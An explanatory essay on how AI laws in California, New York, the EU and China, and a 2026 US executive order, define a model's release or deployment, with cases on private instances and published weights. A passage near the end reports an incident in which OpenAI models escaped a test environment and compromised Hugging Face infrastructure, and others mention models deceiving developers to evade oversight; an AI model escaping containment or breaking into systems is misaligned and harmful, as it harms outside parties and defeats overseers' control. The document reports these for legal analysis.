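# When AI rules depend on public release: private instances, wide access and published weights

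## What it means to release or deploy a model

Releasing an AI model means making it available for people other than its developer to use, study or modify. Deploying it means putting it into practical use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines the terms in roughly this way. Neither definition specifies how many people must have access, or on what terms. This matters because governments have begun to attach duties to release and deployment. A developer may have to publish safety documents once it releases a model, and have far fewer duties before then.

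Suppose that such a duty begins on "public release". A developer keeps its model on its own servers and gives each of a million customers a private instance, meaning a running copy or session that only that customer can use. On a narrow reading, the developer has supplied the model privately a million times and has not released it publicly. On a broader reading, a service that anybody with a credit card can join is about as public as a commercial product gets, even if customers cannot enter each other's instances. Which reading applies depends on the wording of the rule and on how the service is built, because "private instance" can describe at least five different arrangements.

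### Weights and hosted access

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that just holding the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has published, in memory takes 810 gigabytes at the original precision and 405 at reduced precision. Even the smaller figure requires eight high-end graphics chips (GPUs) at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of a server to house them.

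Inference is running a trained model on an input. The model takes in the user's text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Most people never do this on their own machines. They have hosted access, meaning the model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud provider controls, and they reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" only for apps and similar interfaces, and list API access as a separate level. The wider sense is more useful for legal purposes, because in both cases the customer receives the model's outputs but not its weights.

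A developer can both host a model and publish its weights. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how reliably language models operate particle physics software, four of the hosted deployments ran models whose weights anyone could download. The testers ran one model, Llama 3.3 70B, both on local machines and through a hosted service. A customer may therefore have a private session with a model whose weights are already public.

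### Five things a "private instance" can be

Engineers and policy writers use "instance" differently. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a large cloud company runs language models, defines an instance as one running copy of a model that can serve requests, possibly spread over several machines. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it much more narrowly as one user plus one history of interaction, roughly a chat session, so a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which part of a language model could count as a mind, makes a similar distinction. Its physical instance is the hardware running the model and its virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, and a sales contract could promise a customer either.

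The cheapest version to provide is a session on shared servers. The customer has a login and a conversation history that other customers cannot see, and shares nearly everything else. Serving software gathers requests from many customers into one batch, and at each step the GPU reads the weights from its memory once for the whole batch. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured how much energy this saves. With a small model on one GPU, producing the next token took 2.66 joules for a single request and 9.15 joules for a whole batch of 256. The batch produced 256 times the output for about three and a half times the energy, which largely explains why providers batch requests by the hundred.

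A session can also move between servers. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which successive turns of one conversation run in New York, then Texas, then California, on servers that each handle many other conversations at the same time. One customer's private session can therefore use several stored copies of the weights, all held by the provider, and each copy serves many customers. Even with a million private instances of this type, the provider needs only enough copies to handle traffic at the busiest hour.

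Reserving capacity does not necessarily give a customer a separate copy of the model. Microsoft sells access to models in two main categories: standard, where the customer pays per token, and provisioned, where the customer pays for capacity that Microsoft sets aside for that customer's deployment whether or not any requests arrive. *LLMVisor* (2026) describes a design in which customers would reserve fractions of a GPU's time but still send their requests into shared batches, while software tracked each customer's use. With reserved capacity, too, the provider holds the weights. One stored copy may serve a single customer or several, and the customer would have trouble telling which.

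In a single-customer cloud deployment, the running copy itself works for one customer only. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish such dedicated deployments from "serverless" ones, which run on shared infrastructure. The number of copies now does rise with the number of customers, and each copy takes time to set up: Jaiswal and colleagues put the delay at about ten minutes if the cloud region already stores the model and about two hours if the weights must come from another region. (The one customer may of course be a bank with 50,000 staff, all of them using the same copy.)

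Who holds the weights in a cloud deployment depends on who controls the machines, which may be neither the developer nor the customer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers other developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which then makes a full copy of the developer's inference and training software in accounts run by the Bedrock team. AWS keeps one such account per developer in each region, and the developers have no access to them. At that point the developer has given its model to another company, but no customer has received it. A customer can also rent cloud machines and run a model on them itself, which Solaiman and colleagues class as self-hosting. In that case the customer holds the weights, although another company owns the machines.

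Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on extra examples, such as a law firm's old memos, and produces a model with its own weights. When a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer's use. Jaiswal and colleagues would count the tuned version as a different type of model, because they define a type by its architecture and weights together. The customer has exclusive use of the tuned weights but does not hold them, because the provider still stores and runs the model.

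In the last arrangement, the customer keeps a copy of the weights on its own machines, pays for the hardware and decides who may use the copy. Chan and colleagues' main distinction is between centralised deployment, where an organisation runs AI systems for its users, and decentralised deployment, where users run the systems themselves on their own or rented hardware. A copy on the customer's own machines is decentralised, while a private session, reserved capacity, a dedicated deployment and a hosted fine-tuned version are all centralised. A reader cannot tell from the word "private" in a contract which kind of deployment the customer has.

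### From a gradient of release to four cases

Writers on AI policy first placed arrangements like these on a single scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) used seven, including a separate level for "gated downloadable" models, whose weights only approved applicants may download. This approach improved on the debate over "open versus closed", and Bengio and colleagues still use a version of it.

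A single line does not describe the million private instances well, though, because it combines what people get with who gets it. Solaiman had already separated the choice between gated and public access from the choice among hosting, an API and a download. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, went further and split access into three components: which part of the model the developer shares, how people may use it, and who receives it. They also criticized research for concentrating on access for the general public and neglecting other groups, such as governments and outside auditors.

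Four invented cases keep the "what" and the "who" apart.

- **Case A.** The developer vets 40 organisations and gives each a private hosted instance under a confidentiality contract.
- **Case B.** The developer gives a million customers a private hosted instance each, and anyone who accepts the standard terms may join.
- **Case C.** The developer gives 10,000 firms a copy of the weights each, under a contract that bans passing them on.
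- **Case D.** The developer posts the weights online, and anyone may download them.

Case A is a restricted release because the developer chooses who gets access. Case B is general availability, the usual way to sell a commercial chatbot or API. Case C has no settled name, although Brammer's gated download comes close. In Case D, the developer has published the weights. The 2023 gradients place Case B closer to the closed end than Case C, because nobody in Case B gets the weights. If the cases are ranked by how easily a stranger can get access, Case C is more closed than Case B.

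Case C is also the case most likely to turn into another, Case D. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers, case by case. Brammer reports that they leaked online one week after Meta began to take requests. Stability AI had planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, and Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. These episodes are old, and neither involved 10,000 firms with contracts to lose, so they are weak evidence of how often Case C would become Case D. They do show that the change can happen within days. Solaiman judged gating an unreliable technical control on downloads, but acknowledged that it still creates some obstacle.

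### Three questions behind legal tests

Legal tests of release, and older tests of what counts as public, mostly depend on whether anyone outside the developer has access, whether access is open to all, and how many people have it.

If a model counts as released or deployed once anyone outside the developer has access, all four cases qualify. One of the 40 organisations in Case A is enough, as is one of the million customers in Case B. Only use confined to the developer's own staff does not count. The Bedrock arrangement is a borderline case, because a cloud company has received the model but no customer has yet sent it a request.

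Whether a service is open depends on its terms of entry, not on how many people use it. A service that anyone may join is open even if it has only three customers, while a service for 10,000 firms that the developer picked is closed. The word "private" is easily misread here, because in Case B it limits who can look into a customer's session but not who can get a session. In Case C, access is closed if the developer selects the firms. If any firm that signs the contract gets a copy, entry is nearly as open as in Case D, and the only remaining difference is the ban on passing the weights on.

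The counting test requires a choice of unit. A million customers might generate many millions of instances as Chan and colleagues use the term, but far fewer as Jaiswal and colleagues use it, because one running copy serves many users. The 40 organisations in Case A might count as 40 users, or as 400,000 if all are large employers that open the tool to their staff. The count also depends on whether a rule aggregates many separate private dealings into one. Without aggregation, Case B consists of a million supplies to one customer each. In Case D the developer can count downloads from its own site, but not the copies that people then make for one another.

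| Case | What each customer receives | Anyone outside? | Open to all? | How many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outputs of a hosted model | Yes | No | 40 organisations |
| B | Outputs of a hosted model | Yes | Yes, on standard terms | 1,000,000 customers |
| C | The weights | Yes | Not if the developer selects the firms | 10,000 firms |
| D | The weights | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows |

These answers assume that "access" means use of the model. Some rules concern access to the weights instead, which changes the answers in the top half of the table. No customer in Case A or Case B has the weights, so the count is zero, or one if a cloud company hosts the model for the developer. By that measure, Case B is as closed as Case A. Measured by use, Case B is open to the public, as Case D is, and probably to more people, because signing up takes an account and a payment card, while running a large downloaded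 model can require hardware costing a few hundred thousand dollars.

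## Rules triggered by making a model available to anyone outside the company

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all impose important duties when a developer first supplies a model to somebody else. Opening a single private instance for one customer triggers these duties, just as launching a shared service does. The harder cases are those where a developer shares a model only with testers, only with customers abroad, or with nobody at all.

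### "A third party" in California

California's legislature first used different wording in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to meet safety duties before making a covered model available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use. In one version, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, covered models included those that cost more than $100 million to train. Selling a private instance is commercial, so under this wording nobody would have needed to ask whether the instance was public. "Foreseeably public" might also have covered Case C, where a leak is easy to predict. Because of the veto, no court tested either point.

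Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. SB 1047's duties are stricter, but SB 53 is wider in one respect. A developer that gives a single business partner free and confidential use of its model has arguably made neither a commercial nor a public release, but it has still deployed the model under SB 53.

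The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a developer deploys such a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". One third party and one of the four purposes are enough, so a developer that keeps the weights private still deploys the model if it lets a customer use it by sending requests. Since the model only has to be available, a customer who opens an account and never sends a request probably counts too.

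SB 53 does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate", but uses that term to add up a corporate group's revenue, so it is unclear whether lending a model to a sister company counts as deployment. It is also unclear whether giving a model to a cloud company counts. Giving AWS a model for Bedrock fits the wording of the definition of deployment, but arguably AWS is only storing the model for the developer. In practice, the model is clearly deployed once the first cloud customer gets access.

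Under the definition's one exception, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This clearly covers an outside laboratory that checks whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. Customer previews are less clear. If the 40 organisations in Case A pay for access, use the model in their daily work and send back complaints that help the developer improve it, evaluation is a by-product and the exception should not apply. If they instead get two free weeks and a list of tests to run, it probably applies. The definition does not specify whether the developer's or the recipient's purpose counts, and calling a product a "beta" would not settle whether the exception applies.

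The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys the model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and report the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

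A confidential sale to one bank therefore requires the developer to publish information about the model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

A new report is due when the developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. That phrase could greatly affect private instances, because a provider might host thousands of fine-tuned versions, each for one customer. SB 53 sets no threshold, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. Few would choose a test that treated every customer's fine-tuned copy as a new release.

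The other main duties apply whether or not a model is deployed. A large developer must publish and follow its framework even if it has no customers. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a substantial amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The first version had its own definition of "deploy". In the bill text from the New York State Senate, a developer deployed a model by using it or by making it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", except for training, development and evaluation. A company that used a model only for its own office work would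 therefore have deployed it.

The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that definition with California's, which does not cover a developer's own use and omits the word "foreseeably". It also changed "one or more third parties" to "a third party", but one third party is enough under either wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and the transparency reports due at deployment as identical. The remaining differences mostly concern duties that do not depend on deployment.

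| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deployment | Availability to one third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | Same |
| Due at deployment | Public transparency report | Same |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
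| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement |

New York's registration rule applies earliest of all, from development onward. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a large frontier developer that trains a model in Manhattan must register even if it never shows the model to anyone. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Act more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York.

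The same clause could cover private instances because of where the servers are. If a developer runs a Texan customer's instance on machines in New York, the model is operating there, even if nobody in New York can use it.

The rules mostly don't cover intermediaries. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A consultancy that resells private instances to 500 clients therefore owes no transparency report, and the developer already owed one when the consultancy got access. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to publish a required document is a violation. A missing report would most naturally count as one violation however many customers the model had, although the number might affect how severe a court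 considered it.

### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", for money or free of charge. Neither article requires a public offer, so supplying a model to one business customer in France under a secret contract meets the definition.

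Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. The European Commission (2025) expanded the list in its July guidelines. Its nine examples include first making a model available through an API, through a cloud computing service, in a chatbot on a website, or by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Only the example about direct downloads mentions a public catalogue, hub or repository. The list covers nearly every arrangement that a seller might call a private instance.

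The guidelines also consider a model placed on the market once its developer makes it available to "a downstream actor" there, such as a software company that builds products on it. The examples do not bind the courts, and each case needs its own assessment, but they show how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, did not change the Act's core requirements.

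The frequency of private dealings could matter at one point, in deciding whether a supply is commercial. The Commission's general handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. For non-profit bodies, the guide takes into account how regularly they supply the product, as Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes. A charity that lends a model to one partner once might fall outside the definition, and one that does so every week might not. A company selling private instances has no such argument. (The Act does count business users when the Commission decides which models pose systemic risk, but that is a separate matter.)

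A provider that places a model on the market must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are relaxed for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

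Private fine-tuning rarely makes the customer a provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and a law firm fine-tuning on its old memos would use far less. When customers fine-tune through an API, it is not entirely clear who is modifying the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would make the developer the more likely modifier of a hosted instance.

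### Invitations and excluded regions

A developer can keep a model out of general sale by choosing its customers or by refusing to supply the EU, and the two choices have different effects under EU law.

A company that supplies a model only to chosen customers still makes it available under Article 3(10) of the AI Act, which requires a supply but not an open offer. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, citing the danger of misuse in cybercrime. The commentary treats this limit as a way to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk, and does not suggest that invitation-only access takes a model outside the Act.

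A developer can avoid being a model's provider by refusing to supply the Union market, but under the guidelines it must do so explicitly. Suppose an American developer gives a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. The Commission then considers the model placed on the Union market and the American developer its provider, even if their contract doesn't mention the Union and the developer never intended to have European customers. The Canadian company is the provider instead only if the American developer has excluded distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products.

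The guidelines leave unclear how the rules apply to a common kind of customer, the multinational company. For example, a bank in New York might buy a private instance that its analysts in Frankfurt use through the company network. The contract is American and the servers may be too, but some of the use takes place in Germany. Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how "on the Union market" will be interpreted. A cautious developer would either treat the Frankfurt office as a Union customer or block its access. If a developer based outside the EU chooses the first option, it must appoint a representative in the Union before placing the model on the market.

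### When nobody outside has access

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, or with no plan to release it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. He also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

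California and New York regulate internal use through separate duties instead of widening the definition of "deploy" to cover it. Large developers must address catastrophic risk from internal use in their published frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Developers must publish a report when they first make a model available to an outside customer.

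*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Kwon and Casper of MIT, identifies three weaknesses in such rules. First, their scope is unclear. Both states require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Second, assessments can go out of date. A company could assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February, and still regard each change as too small to report. Third, officials cannot see what they are supposed to supervise. They receive summaries without the underlying data, and a model with no customers produces no complaints, press coverage or outside tests. New York's register names the developers but does not list their internal models.

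Kwon and Casper also discuss a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "deploy" as releasing a model or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". They read this as excluding internal use. The wording is also a problem for private instances, because a hosted model stays in the developer's custody however many outsiders can use it. The bill is probably meant to cover access by people outside the company, but a developer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover hosted models. The wording "available to a third party" rules out that argument.

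The position in the EU is more contested. Under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines list the reverse case as their ninth example of placing on the market, which covers a model used for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. An unreleased model that screens every message to a public chatbot for abuse would seem to qualify, because the service depends on the model even though nobody outside the company uses it.

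The Commission's inference is open to challenge, because a recital that exempts some internal uses does not establish that every other internal use places a model on the market. That conclusion has to come from Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which refer to supply.

Pistillo's commentary, which grew out of a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in December 2025, offers two ways to treat a company's internal use of a model as "placing on the market". The first stretches the definition so that a company providing a model to its own staff for business purposes is supplying it for use in a commercial activity. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", a separate term that the Act uses for AI systems and that expressly includes a provider's own use.

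His second argument, which he finds more persuasive, relies on that separate term. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff at AI companies mostly use models through coding assistants and research agents, which are systems, so most models in serious internal use would fall under the Act. Pistillo adds that excluding them would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but leave out the most capable models.

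The opposing reading, that the Act mostly does not cover purely internal models, starts from the scope article. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the same sentence mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act. Pistillo's better argument also rests on a recital, and under the case law he cites, a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override it.

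Both sides have a strong case for different models. A prototype that researchers are still testing fits the exclusions closely. A model that has been writing a company's production code for six months is hard to describe as a prototype, and Pistillo argues that the exemption for scientific research does not apply to it, because that exemption covers only models and systems made and used solely for science. He says the Act does cover research aimed at better products once the tool is in service. Kwon and Casper largely agree that integrating an internal model into a system brings it under the Act, but they maintain that regulators will not receive the detailed reports on internal models, because those are due when a developer places a model on the market. If integration counts as placing a model on the market, those reports should be due as well.

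In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes the pre-release model involved as an internal research prototype that "was never intended for public release". A later OpenAI technical report found that an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the case to argue that models a company never releases may still fall under the AI Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise.

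OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not do so for future ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, about a separate incident involving OpenAI's agents, gives the opposing argument: the duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI maintains that it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's disclosure does not settle whether the Act required it, since a company may report out of caution or because a model it already sells also took part. The incident is also close to the worst available case for Andrš's position, because Article 2(8) most clearly excludes prototypes under evaluation. A similar break-in by an agent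 in everyday use at the company would test that position far better.

California's incident rule applies whether or not a model has been released, but its threshold is high. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company would not by itself fall into any of these categories.

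### What this means for Cases A to D

The results below assume that the model is large enough for each law to apply.

In Case A, giving 40 vetted organisations access to the model counts as deployment in California and, from January 2027, in New York, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The confidentiality contracts do not postpone the public report. In the EU, the developer has placed the model on the market if at least one of the 40 receives it there. An American developer with 40 American customers may have no EU duties if none of them uses the model in Europe or builds it into products for sale there.

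Case B crosses each threshold with its first customer. The other 999,999 customers add no new release duty under any of the three laws, although a substantially modified version may require a new report. Case C crosses each threshold with its first copy, which is both a supply to a third party and one of the Commission's examples. Case C also has the largest risk of entering the EU by accident, because any of the 10,000 firms could build its copy into a product and sell it there.

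In Case D, the developer's duties begin when it uploads the weights, even if it doesn't know of a single recipient. The Commission's example is the upload itself, and a model that anyone can download is available to third parties before the first download. Signing a secret contract with a single customer in Paris triggers the duties in the same way.

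## Rules triggered by offering a model to the public

A confidential sale to one customer is enough to trigger duties in California and the EU, but it may trigger none under China's main rules on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public. Some developers have made promises that also depend on whether a model is offered to the public. Most press accounts of the US government's 2026 scheme for examining powerful models early referred to the public too, but the text of the scheme refers to a much smaller group.

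### Services for the public in China

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, and several ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Article 2 applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. It excludes companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop or use the technology without providing such services to the public. The Measures therefore don't cover a Chinese bank that runs a model only for its own analysts or a university laboratory that trains a model for an experiment.

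The Measures are less clear about the company that sells the bank its model, because they do not define "public". On a narrow reading, they do not cover the seller either, since only the bank's staff can use the service. On a broader reading, businesses are part of the public, at least when any business can buy, so the Measures would cover the seller. Lawyers writing on the Open Legal Blog Archive (2023) expected regulators to decide case by case until they issued further guidance, and warned that a broad interpretation could blur the exclusion for companies.

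Article 22 makes things harder for sellers because its definition of a provider includes supplying a service through "a programmable interface or other means" (Library of Congress, 2023). Suppose a developer sells API access to a travel agency, which puts a chatbot on its website. The agency is clearly serving the public, and the developer arguably is too, through the API. Liu, Farmer and colleagues (2023), writing for the law firm Pillsbury, noted that a broad interpretation of the definitions would cover developers as well as providers. A developer that contracts only with businesses would then need to know what each customer does with the model.

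The heaviest duties apply only to some public services. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The provider of a tax-accounting assistant open to everyone in China could therefore have a good argument that it needs neither.

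Giving each customer a private instance probably doesn't help a seller avoid the Measures. Ordinary chatbots already keep each user's conversations private from other users. If that took a service outside Article 2, the Measures would cover almost none of the consumer chatbots that prompted them. Dedicated hardware shouldn't matter either, because Article 2 concerns who receives the service, not how the provider arranges its servers.

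Under Article 20 of the Measures, regulators may also take technical and other measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, although the Measures do not forbid Chinese companies or consumers to use foreign services. A developer abroad could therefore have its service blocked because of customers in China it never sought.

### Promises about public release

Developers sometimes tie their own commitments to public release. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a report with the weights. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this process, on January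 5, 2026.

This wording covers models for the public and for Anthropic's own staff, but not a model that only selected customers can use. In practice the gap is small, because a developer rarely sells a model that its own staff don't use, and heavy use by staff brings the model under the promise. "Significant" is as vague here as "extensively" is in the California and New York laws. But if a version that Anthropic fine-tuned and hosted for a single law firm counts as a separate model, Anthropic has not promised to keep it, because the public couldn't use it and Anthropic's staff would have little reason to.

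Keeping a file costs little, and Anthropic itself calls the promise a low-cost first step, so the company has little reason to interpret "release" narrowly. Developers have more reason to do so if they have promised to publish something. In 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" through some of its products. It published the model card, a summary of what a model can do and how the developer tested it, late and without key safety results. Fortune quoted the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston, who suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of holding back the results until all its users could have the model. Bankston was guessing about the policy, but such a policy would let a developer postpone its safety report for as long as it called the product a preview, even if outsiders were already using it.

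Agreements between developers and the US government use similar wording. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. If a developer took "before public release" literally, it could sell a model to 40 chosen companies for years without having to give CAISI access.

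### "Other trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Coverage therefore depends on a model's cyber abilities, and its audience affects only the timing.

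Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers would be able to give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) instead describes the order as asking companies to share previews with the government before public release, and TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* similarly refers to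 government visibility before systems reach the public.

Suppose a developer plans to give its partners access on June 1 and open the model to everyone on July 1. Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days could start on May 2, and its experts could finish before any partner had access. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, they would start on June 1, and the government would get the model on the same day as the partners. Ordinary customers can face a delay longer than the 30 days because public release typically follows the partner phase, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick.

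The wording matters even more for a model that never reaches the public. If a developer sells only to 40 vetted organisations, a window before "public release" never opens, while a window before release to trusted partners opens before the first customer gets access. The order has the opposite gap. If a developer skips the partner stage and launches straight to everyone, section 3(b)(ii), read literally, gives no date from which to count back. Officials would presumably treat a release to everyone as including the partners, but the drafters seem to have assumed that partners always get access first.

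Trusted partners could also become a large group. Section 2(c) of the order directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The United States has thousands of these authorities and operators. If they all became trusted partners, the model would have about as many customers as Case C has firms, but it still wouldn't be open to the public, because somebody would have chosen each of them.

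None of this binds a developer, so one that misreads the trigger breaks no law. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government gets no power to approve or block a launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five days or none. A draft had allowed 90 days, and an early version would have made the process compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order's wording could still matter a great deal if Congress ever copied it into a law.

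The agencies finished the framework at the beginning of August, and the White House showed it to a selected group of companies without publishing it. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the thresholds and the list of trusted partners stayed secret. The best account of the contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), who described a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without a clear definition of either. The framework leaves out open models. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions. That request is about how finished a model should be when the government tests it, and doesn't necessarily change when the 30 days start.

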